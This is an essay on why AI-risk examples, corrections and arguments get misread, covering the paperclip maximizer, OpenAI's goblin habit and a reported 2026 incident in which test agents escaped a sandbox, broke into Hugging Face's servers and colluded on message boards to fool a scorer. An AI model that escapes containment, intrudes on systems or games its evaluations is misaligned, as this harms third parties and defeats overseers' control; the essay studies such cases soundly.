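A reader can accept a correction and still keep the conclusion they drew from the false report. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) asked 263 Americans to read a news article about a fictional fraud and then showed half of them a correction. The correction weakened readers' belief in the fraud more than their inferences about the accused person's character. A second study, of 429 Dutch adults, found the same pattern with several formats of correction. The researchers argue that this happens because a correction usually removes the evidence without addressing the conclusion.

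Something similar could happen with the drone story. A reader may accept that no simulation took place and still think that military AI would turn on its operators. Readers in the fraud study had no good reason to keep their bad opinion of the accused person, because the researchers had invented that person and the article was the only evidence. But a reader of the drone story may have other reasons for the belief. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and Russell's argument about the coffee robot doesn't depend on any simulation. The correction should lower a reader's confidence in the conclusion only as far as the reader had relied on the simulation.

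Many AI risk examples contain no false fact to withdraw. Everyone who argued about the Outcome Pump agreed that the mother dies, but they disagreed about what her death was supposed to illustrate. An experimenter can count a mention of paint and gas as an error because the closet was empty, but nobody could have scored the debate between Yudkowsky and Barnett that way. The effect sizes from correction experiments therefore apply well to the drone, the tanks and the TaskRabbit worker, but much less to the Pump or the paperclips.

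The advantage of a correction from the original source may not carry over to misread AI risk examples either. Hamilton knew whether he had run a simulation, so his statement nearly settled the question. An author is a good source on what he meant, but readers can check his account against the text. Several of Yudkowsky's readers did so and disagreed with him.

The advice to supply an alternative explanation is more likely to carry over to AI risk examples, because people often misread them by assuming a cause. Readers of the paperclip example, for instance, assume that a human told the AI to make paperclips. Other misreadings may not involve an assumed cause, such as when people quote an "up to 96%" blackmail rate without its conditions.

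### How many people see the correction?

Even if most corrections work at least partly, many false beliefs last. Nyhan argues that this is because corrections often fail to reach the right people, and their effects fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the claim. Barack Obama's release of his full birth certificate in April 2011 was about as definitive as a correction can be. More Americans then believed that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level.

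Nyhan cites a study that measured how many Americans fact-checks reached in the weeks before the 2016 election. Fewer than half of those who visited an untrustworthy website also visited one of the main national fact-checking sites. Of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. Some of the others may have heard the correction elsewhere, and people who read untrustworthy political sites probably differ from people who read about AI. The 3% figure is still relevant because it describes corrections published on a separate page, as ARC Evals's transcript and Gwern's essay on the tanks were.

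A note attached to the claim avoids this problem, as long as it appears in time. In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that attaching a Community Note to a post on X reduced its later reposts by nearly half. Over a post's whole life, though, the reduction was only a little over a tenth, because most reposts came before the note. The note about GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker dates from October 2024, but the story had been circulating since March 2023. A late note can still help if someone has just posted the story again, as had happened in that case. Fewer reposts also don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

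Scientific retractions are a harder test of annotation. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually marks the paper and leaves it available, much as Yudkowsky left his essay in place under a note. Those who later cite the paper are researchers, who have professional reasons to check. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and reported in 2021 that only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have cited a retracted paper for a detail that was still sound. Others probably never saw the notice because they worked from a saved copy or took the reference from another article. People who learn the paperclip story from a video or a colleague would likewise miss LessWrong's historical note.

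### The 38 witnesses

Teachers relied for decades on the story of Kitty Genovese, a young woman murdered in New York in 1964, before psychologists corrected it. Two weeks after her death, the New York Times reported on its front page that 38 of her neighbours had watched the attack for more than half an hour and that none had called the police during it. Psychology textbooks used the story to introduce the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when they think others are present.

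Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins reexamined the evidence and argued in *American Psychologist* in 2007 that there was no good evidence that 38 people saw the murder, or that everyone who noticed something did nothing. In 2016, the Times acknowledged in its obituary of the murderer that its article had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived. That was 52 years after the story appeared, whereas Hamilton's correction came after about ten days.

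A teacher who stops telling the Genovese story can still teach the bystander effect with a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students took part in a discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Dietterich's insects can replace the tanks in the same way.

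Manning, Levine and Collins argued that the false story had done harm, even though it introduced a real finding, because it encouraged psychologists to see groups mainly as an obstacle to helping and to neglect the ways groups make people more likely to help. This is a serious objection to Neil Fraser's view that it doesn't matter whether the tank story is true, because a vivid false example can teach a correct principle and still draw attention away from other things worth studying.

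### Renaming schizophrenia in Japan

The strongest case of a successful renaming comes from psychiatry. The Japanese term for schizophrenia was *seishin bunretsu byo*, or "mind-split disease". An organisation of patients' families asked for a new name in 1993, and in 2002 the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology adopted *togo shitcho sho*, or "integration disorder". Mitsumoto Sato reported in *World Psychiatry* in 2006 that the new term had replaced the old one in about 78% of cases seven months after the change. The share of patients whose doctors told them their diagnosis rose from about 37% to about 70% within three years.

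Psychiatrists could bring this about because they write the diagnoses. Patients, families and officials mostly learn the name of the illness from them, so their professional society's decision soon reached almost everyone who needed the word. The LessWrong editors controlled one page about an example that most people learn elsewhere. Three years later, the old name was still far more common than "squiggle maximizer" in the titles on that page.

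Even the Japanese figures don't show how much the new name achieved by itself. The profession introduced it together with a new account of the disorder, as a treatable condition that arises from a person's vulnerability and from stress. Doctors may have become more willing to tell patients the truth because they had something more hopeful to explain. Their greater openness is also weak evidence of what the public thought of people with the illness.

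## Are new examples misread less than old ones?

A correction or a new name has to compete with a story that people already know. A new example avoids this problem, at least with an audience that has never heard it, and speakers can choose one that makes a known misreading less likely. But people have misread the replacements too, sometimes in the same way as the originals.

### What a new example can do

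Some newcomers think the paperclip maximizer is a machine that turns evil. McDonald, in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, suggests that they assume anything intelligent must have a moral sense, and so blame the AI for behaving immorally when it was up to people to give it the right values. As an alternative, he offers the true story of six rooks at Puy du Fou, a park in France. Staff taught them to put litter in a box that released a treat for each piece. This mostly worked, but the birds sometimes dropped in bits of wood instead.

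Few people expect a crow to share human values, so readers are less likely to conclude that the birds went bad and more likely to ask what the box was rewarding. However, in the magazine report that McDonald quotes, the birds "would try to trick" their trainer, which again suggests some of the bad intent he wanted to remove.

The crow example also doesn't show why a badly chosen reward would be dangerous. McDonald gets from wood in a box to a catastrophe by adding the orthogonality thesis, which he states more strongly than Bostrom does, as the claim that intelligence and moral sense are uncorrelated. He uses the crows to prepare newcomers for the paperclip example, which he doesn't want to retire.

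Another reason to replace an old example is that AI has changed. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), Peter Salib and his co-author describe a version of Bostrom's story in which an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting them again. Salib and his co-author find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. They argue that language models learn by imitating human text, so their goals should be roughly human, and that they don't seem to maximize anything.

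This is mostly an objection to the paperclip argument, so a better story for the same argument wouldn't answer it. Salib and his co-author want people to worry about something else, such as humans and AIs competing for scarce resources. They also warn that their description of AI may not stay accurate. Developers train newer "reasoning" models partly by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, which could bring back the strange behaviour that imitation had reduced. An example that matches current systems may therefore need replacing when the systems change.

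### Stamps and a cauldron

Rob Miles's stamp collector story replaces the paperclips with stamps but keeps almost everything else. A man who collects stamps builds an AI to get him as many as possible, and it ends up making them out of everything it can reach, including people. There is still an owner who wanted something and a machine that went too far in supplying it, so someone who misses Yudkowsky's lesson in the paperclip story will probably miss it here too. Miles may have wanted to teach only the popular lesson, which the story teaches well.

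Soares's *Fantasia* example, with the broom and the cauldron, was a more deliberate choice. Someone who had worked with him and Yudkowsky explained the choice in the discussion of Barnett's post. Filling a bucket seems easy, but MIRI's researchers couldn't write a simple formal description of a powerful optimizer that would do it without serious side effects. They hoped the contrast would annoy readers into working out the missing mathematics. They used a children's cartoon to show that this was a toy problem about definitions, because photographs of factory robots would have made it look like an engineering challenge.

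Another commenter had understood the example as a prediction about everyday tasks. As the commenter remembered it, MIRI had repeatedly said that nobody knew how to get a general-purpose AI to do something simple without it wanting to take over the world, and had never called the bucket an allegory. The commenter thought MIRI should change its mind because GPT-4 could do simple tasks safely. Soares's colleague answered that it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would treat filling a bucket as the test. The commenter replied that this missed the point, which was about general AI, and that GPT-4 roughly qualified as one.

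The critic may not have misread the example. Soares had limited his claims to systems with certain abilities, such as being "smart enough to recognize that shutdown will lower its score", and the critic thought GPT-4 was smart enough for that. But the cartoon didn't prevent the argument. Viewers could tell from it that the problem was simplified, but not which features to ignore. The colleague now leans towards a different example, the "strawberry problem", in which an AI has to produce two strawberries identical down to their cells without doing any damage along the way.

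### OpenAI's goblins

Examples drawn from real events avoid the objection that nobody would build such a machine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and researchers traced it to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

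OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful, nerdy answers. Researchers found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without either word. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures increased elsewhere at nearly the same rate. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training data, which strengthens any habits in those answers.

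OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training when researchers found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. The company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to curb these mentions.

About a week after OpenAI published its account, a LessWrong post proposed the goblins as the new paperclips. Critics of the paperclip story often reply that a runaway AI would need to be a sophisticated strategist. The post's author argued that the goblins spread without any strategist, because a narrow reward affected behavior outside the situation it was meant for. The author accepted that Bostrom's catastrophe also requires an AI that has its own goals and seeks resources. The author added that people noticed the goblins only because they could search for a single odd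 word, and that the next unwanted habit may be harder to find.

The goblin example prevents the most common misreading of the paperclip example. Nobody asked for goblins, so a listener has to look for their source in the training, which is close to the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended. But the goblins were a verbal habit, not a goal, and GPT-5.5 didn't gather resources to mention them more often. The example shows how training can produce something nobody wanted, but gives no reason to think the result will seek power.

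The LessWrong post also shows how quickly a new example can lose its details. Its author wrote that the fix was to ask the model nicely, and left out the changes to the reward and the training data. The author also gave the paperclips a third meaning by describing the story as one about a shortcut that spreads beyond its original setting, an idea that isn't in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

### Using several examples

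The LessWrong user who contrasted Yudkowsky's two versions of the paperclip story instead suggested explaining an idea with several metaphors. A listener may misunderstand each of them, but probably in different ways. The errors then tend to cancel out, and what the metaphors have in common is closer to what the speaker meant. Barnett may have wanted more examples in his post for the same reason.

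If 30% of listeners misread each of three examples and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% will misread all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the same people make the same mistake each time, 30% will misread all three. The examples therefore have to differ in whatever causes the misreading. Adding the stamp collector example to the paperclip one doesn't help, because both stories have an owner who gave the order.

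The crows and the goblins can both be used to teach that training strengthens whatever earns a reward, even if people wanted something else. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI recalls a third example, an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

| Example | Likely wrong lesson | Why another example counts against it |
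|---|---|---|
| Crows that put wood in the litter box | Clever animals like to cheat | The boat-racing agent was a simple program with no idea of cheating |
| Boat that circles for points | Video games have bugs | The crows did the same sort of thing without any software |
| Chatbot that mentions goblins | Someone told it to be whimsical | Nobody told the crows to collect wood or the boat to circle |

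A listener who hears all three can't easily keep any of these wrong lessons. But in all three, the reward favoured something people didn't want, so a listener could conclude that a more carefully designed reward would solve the whole problem. To prevent this, the speaker needs an example where the reward was right and the system still learned the wrong goal, such as Hubinger and colleagues' maze with the red doors. The three examples are also harmless, so they won't persuade anyone that the problem is serious.

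Teachers have time to give several examples, but headline writers usually don't. Listeners may also remember only the most entertaining example, which leaves the speaker relying on one again. Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand AI risk better after three examples than after one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious real event took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The company had deliberately weakened the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. It had also tried to keep them off the internet, but without being told to, they got online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

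In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" that took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Most of the press told the story this way. Toohey (2026) wrote in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out* that the models escaped to steal the answer key, and Doan and Anderson wrote in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the models were searching for test answers. Hugging Face also said that an agent broke in to steal the answer key, in a summary quoted by the Romanian newspaper Libertatea in *Șocul cibernetic OpenAI se extinde*.

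Five weeks later, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up a message board to share information, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would reject a flag unless they had obtained it in the intended way, which was impossible for many of them because their tasks were broken. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer.

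OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a model had obtained its flag, so the agents did all this for no gain in score. Much like the AI in the story of the million paperclips, they already had what the task asked for, doubted that it would count, and took extreme measures to make sure. The cause was different, since Bostrom's AI could never be completely certain of its count, while the agents were wrong about the scorer. This happened only 14 months after Salib and his co-author had found such behaviour hard to imagine in a language model, though they had warned that newer training methods might change that.

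The two explanations of the attack overlap. On the day the investigators published their findings, OpenAI still called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", although it also described agents that already had the right flag and continued because of the scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer, and that finding solutions was among the other reasons. So some agents probably were looking for answers. Journalists who wrote in July about a stolen answer key were repeating what both companies had told them, much as the first reports of the rogue drone repeated what Colonel Hamilton said on stage.

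Some outlets added mistakes of their own. The headline of Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026) is wrong on two points. OpenAI later said that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the hacking hadn't improved any scores. OpenAI's phrase "pre-release model" probably caused the first mistake. According to a subheading in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the AI didn't know it was hacking, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway.

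Toohey also wrote that OpenAI had dared its models to break into things and that they "took it too literally". This is the popular reading of the paperclip maximizer, that the machine follows an order too well. That reading doesn't fit this case, because the order was to attack a particular piece of software, and one agent noted in its reasoning that this didn't include Hugging Face. So even a new example can be misread in the same way as an earlier one.

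Reporting improved after the investigators published. SC Media UK's headline, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, is fairly close to what they found.

### Are real events better examples?

LeCun dismissed Russell's coffee robot example because he expected clever engineers to include safeguards. No thought experiment could answer that objection, but in the 2026 attack, models got past the safeguards their engineers had included. The attack is also more convincing than the blackmail tests because no researcher had designed a story to provoke it.

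But the account of a real event can change. Bostrom's paperclip story is fixed, whereas a teacher who started using the Hugging Face attack in July had to revise the stated motive in August. The account could change again, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, so presenting the attack as a clear case of inner or outer misalignment goes beyond their findings.

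Retellings also tend to leave out the technical conditions. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Most of the trouble seems to have come from agents that had no legitimate way to succeed and rarely gave up. Someone who doesn't hear this, or doesn't know about the weakened refusals, may think OpenAI's models attack other companies during ordinary work. The conditions don't excuse what happened, since people will sometimes give AI systems impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI did here.

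A real event also has a particular cause, and people may think that fixing that cause solves the problem. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, the Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine says the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. This isn't a misreading, because he expects goal-seeking systems to take routes nobody intended and concludes that the barriers have to be outside the AI's control. But a less careful reader could conclude that OpenAI only needed a better barrier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security.

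Both events are good evidence against relying on a single fix. Agents had used an earlier message board, and in early July their activity crashed the system that hosted it. OpenAI blocked one of their routes to greater access, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the board. By 8 July agents had created a new one, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. The goblins also came back in GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had retired the personality that started them. If a speaker includes the failed fix, either story becomes a little longer but much harder to dismiss as a solved problem.

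None of this shows whether new examples are misread more or less often than old ones. There are few recorded misreadings of the crow example, but probably few people have heard of it, while the paperclip example has been famous for years. A fair comparison would involve showing both to people who know neither and asking them what each was about.

Until someone does that, speakers can at least avoid relying on the details most likely to change. One safe version of the Hugging Face story is that OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test, although nobody had told them to break in. This is true whether they were looking for the answers or for a way to fool the scorer.

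## Are abstract arguments misread less than stories?

Every example contains details that can mislead listeners, such as the owner's order in the popular paperclip story. An abstract argument leaves those details out, so critics can say more exactly what they disagree with. But listeners may forget the argument sooner, and its technical terms can mislead them too.

### The paperclip story as an argument

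Without the owner, the order and the paperclips, the popular story might become this argument:

1. People will build an AI that could defeat any attempt to stop it.
2. Its developers will want it to do something good, but it will end up with a goal that leaves out most of what people value.
3. It will pursue this goal without limit, instead of stopping once it has achieved enough.
4. An AI that pursues almost any goal without limit can do better with more matter and energy, including what people need to stay alive.
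5. Nobody will find and correct the goal while the AI is still weak enough to control.

Conclusion: the AI will take what people need to stay alive, and they will die.

The popular story obscures premise 2. In it, the AI wants paperclips because it was told to make them, so a listener never has to ask how developers who wanted something good could fail to get it. Once the premise is stated, LeCun's remark about stupid designers becomes an objection to it, and anyone defending it has to discuss how training works. Salib and his co-author would reject premise 3, because they doubt that language models maximize anything. An engineer who expects to catch bad goals in weaker systems would reject premise 5. All of them might call the paperclip story silly, and a listener couldn't tell from that which premise each of them rejects.

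The numbered version also addresses a LessWrong commenter's worry that people who reject the paperclip story will reject AI risk as a whole. Its premises don't mention a company or an order, so showing that no company would ask for unlimited paperclips doesn't refute them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a much longer argument of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, they give about a 5% chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Several reviewers then gave their own probabilities, so readers can see which premises the reviewers disagree about. Soares's overall estimate was more than 77%, while others' were below 1%.

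A list of premises can also mislead people. Yudkowsky has described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. A person who cautiously gives each of the five paperclip premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 33% for the conclusion. At 95% each, the result is 77%. They may also forget that the conclusion could come true in some other way, and take the result as the chance of any AI disaster.

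### What people remember and pass on

An argument is not much use to people who have forgotten it. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared how long stories and statistics influence people's beliefs. Participants read a statistic about many reviews for some products, and a story about one customer's experience for others. They guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, first straight away and again a day later.

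By the next day, the average effect of a statistic on people's guesses had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for a story. The researchers attribute this to a story's details giving people more to recognise when a later question reminds them of it, whereas statistics about different products are similar enough to confuse with each other.

This is good evidence that stories help people remember, but the comparison was with statistics rather than arguments. An argument might be easier to remember than a statistic because the links between its premises help people reconstruct it, or harder because it has several premises. Being easy to remember can also make stories harmful. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the same researchers warned that people can keep mistaken beliefs for a long time if unrepresentative stories strongly affect what they think.

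Recall, persuasion and accurate understanding are different outcomes. Recall is whether people remember the message, persuasion is whether it changed their opinions or behaviour, and accurate understanding is whether they can say what the speaker was claiming. Someone who remembers the paperclips after ten years, and now worries about AI because an owner might give it a careless order, has remembered the story and been persuaded by it without learning Yudkowsky's lesson.

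Stories may make people more confident in their mistakes. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs they formed after false stories than after false numbers, although the beliefs based on stories were further from what a rational person would have concluded. The effect also seemed to occur in people who said the story had not influenced them.

Most people hear about AI risk from someone who heard about it from someone else, so how well a message survives retelling also matters. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested this with chains of ten people (*PNAS*, 2015). The first person in each chain read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, then told the second person, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain. People passed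 on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more faithfully than the facts, because they reshaped the message to fit what they already thought.

The triclosan messages were mostly facts about risks and benefits, so factual information can also become badly distorted. An argument also needs all its parts. Suppose each of the five paperclip premises has an independent 90% chance of surviving a retelling. All five would survive one retelling 59% of the time, and three retellings only 21% of the time. If premise 2 drops out, the next listener has to guess why the AI has a harmful goal. They may well guess that somebody gave it a bad order, which is the popular misreading, even if the retelling never mentioned paperclips.

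### Experiments on messages about risk

The closest thing to a direct comparison between an argument and a scenario is a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Each expert received one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt in which Russell summarises the fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies
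- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The texts also differed in author, age and subject, so any difference would have been hard to attribute to storytelling. Readers thought best of Russell's excerpt. One expert complained that an assigned text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

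In a larger experiment led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 members of the public read a short text about an AI risk such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Half the texts focused on one victim, and half used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but those about one victim raised it slightly more. The write-up, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, attributes the difference to vividness, although a figure caption contradicts the main text about which versions readers found more vivid.

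The write-up also recommends replacing Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which is hard to find frightening, with a passage about AIs earning money and renting hardware until there are billions of them. The passage is easier to imagine, but it is about how AIs could become numerous and rich, whereas the strawberry problem is about whether anyone could safely give a powerful AI a small task. A speaker who followed this advice might worry the audience more without conveying the original point.

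Stories don't always persuade people either, even when they have a strong emotional effect. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives with help from an AI. Participants in one experiment imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to research training, and those in the other imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Writing these stories made the risk feel closer than reading an ordinary story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect on views about science funding was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. A climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), also found that personal narratives had a limited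 effect even when they increased emotional engagement.

Message tests by campaigners mostly examine which risk to discuss, rather than whether to use a story or an abstract argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, worry the public more than extinction does. A speaker could discuss either risk with or without a story.

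None of these researchers asked participants to explain the argument they had just read. A better test would be to give one group the paperclip story and another the five premises, then ask everyone a week later where the AI's goal came from. If most story readers answered "its owner" and most premise readers answered something like "training went wrong", speakers would have a good reason to give up the story, even if fewer people remembered the premises.

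### Technical words can mislead too

Barnett's argument about value identification contained no story, and readers misunderstood it despite his caveats. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem extends well beyond a few careless readers. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (February 2024), he argues that the field's vocabulary leads people to assume conclusions that nobody has justified.

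Turner starts from an old memo about AI programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". The memo suggests that they call such a part "G0034" instead, and then see whether they can convince anyone that it understands something. Turner thinks alignment researchers make the same mistake with words such as "agent", "optimal" and "reward".

"Reward" is probably the clearest case. In ordinary English, a reward is something you want, but in reinforcement learning it is a number that the training process uses to adjust a system, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. A reader who confuses the two meanings can conclude, without any reason, that a trained AI will want as much reward as possible, which Turner thinks is probably false.

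The abstract version of Russell's coffee robot begins with an agent that maximizes expected reward. A company that rewards a robot for fetching coffee during training may not get such an agent, but the word "reward" makes this easy to overlook.

Turner estimated that he had wasted about 3,000 hours because of these "word games". He also made the much stronger claim that a lot of the case for accidental harm from AI depends on them. One commenter agreed that the terms are suggestive but pointed out that this is hardly evidence that the case for risk depends on them. The commenter suggested replacing "reward" in an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra with "thing that resulted in reinforcement in an online RL context", and thought the argument would still hold. Another participant disagreed, saying that without the word it is harder to justify favouring one guess about an AI's long-term goals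 over others.

Replacing the word is a good test, and people can apply it to one premise at a time. It is less useful for testing the broader claim, which would require applying it to many arguments. Turner said in the comments that he hadn't written the post to support that claim and was only mentioning it as something else he believed.

Another commenter thought it better to police arguments than words. This commenter uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, not anticipation by an inner consciousness, and would find it tiresome to say so every time. Turner replied that he generally criticises terms only when he sees a mistake in reasoning. But he also thought that loaded terms make careful reasoning harder, especially for new researchers, and will inevitably mislead some of them.

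Several people recommended asking for a concrete example whenever a term seems vague. One imagined someone claiming that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" and then explaining it with a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. The listener can then ask what it means for an AI to want shoes, or whether anything would stop it from using every resource it finds. This example, meant to clarify a misleading abstraction, is much like the paperclip maximizer. Giving such an example works well in conversation because the listener can question it before drawing any conclusion.

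Among the general public, suggestive words may matter less than Turner fears. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about AI in two versions. One described language models with phrases like "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared how readers' opinions changed on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

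Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single sitting can change some opinions. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control. They may have become more negative about AI in general without taking in the argument about loss of control.

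Hou and colleagues acknowledge that anthropomorphic language could still have an effect over months or years. Their study also doesn't test Turner's main worry, which is about researchers who reason with these words every day. A member of the public who reads that a model "thinks" isn't trying to draw conclusions from the word.

A simpler drawback of abstract terms is that many listeners don't know them. In Field's survey, 63% of the AI experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The summary at the top of the paper gets this result slightly wrong, even though no story is involved. It states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

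### A book that uses both

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tried to combine an argument with a story. The first part argues for the book's general claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The second part, "One Extinction Scenario", is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and its title makes clear that this is only one way extinction could happen.

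MIRI also published an online supplement with a page of answers to common questions for each chapter. According to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the book covers "the entire core argument" by itself, and the supplement is for readers with a particular question or objection. In principle, readers can remember the scenario, critics can check the argument, and the supplement can answer objections without slowing down the book. But someone who hears about Sable from a friend probably won't hear the title of that part or see the supplement.

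Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book had far too much story in it, since nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction. In the chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, but found almost no research on real systems. They found it hard to reply to an extended metaphor when its writers "do not cleanly lay out their premises".

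They still identified several premises. They disputed the claim that training gives AIs unpredictable goals, arguing that people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. They also rejected the claim that engineers get only one try. They argued that AIs will pass through many levels of power, so people can find and correct problems along the way. These objections correspond fairly closely to premises 2 and 5 of the paperclip argument, so a determined critic can evidently extract premises from a book full of parables. But this takes more work, and the authors can always answer that the critic extracted the wrong premises.

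Barnett and colleagues also object less to the use of stories than they first appear to. They use plenty of examples themselves, including a coworker whose homemade cookies might be poisoned, several generations of genetically enhanced humans, and Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't take over the world. These are easier to follow than the book's stories about aliens because each comes directly after the claim it supports. Their more serious complaint is that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about today's AIs, and rewriting the parables as numbered premises wouldn't fix that.

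A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence should count. This is a fair general point, since people can learn from reasoning about a system that doesn't exist yet. But Barnett and colleagues partly allow for this, saying they want only a theory with evidence behind it, not an actual unfriendly superintelligence. A stronger reply might be that their complaint applies to both sides. If a pessimistic theory and an optimistic one predict the same behaviour from weak systems, observing those systems can't decide between them. Barnett and colleagues would probably deny that the predictions are the same, because they think the pessimistic theory implies that people should already be catching AIs in plots to kill everyone.

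The word "alien" causes trouble in this dispute much as "reward" does in Turner's. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI blackmail and antisemitism as signs of alien drives, and their critics answer that such behaviour is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a person. But premise 2 only requires a goal that leaves out most of what people value. A very powerful AI with the motives of a human tyrant would also be dangerous, so the critics could be right that "alien" is the wrong word without having answered the argument.

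There is some evidence that the book's case persuades people when one of its authors presents it in person. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book and answered questions and counterarguments. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

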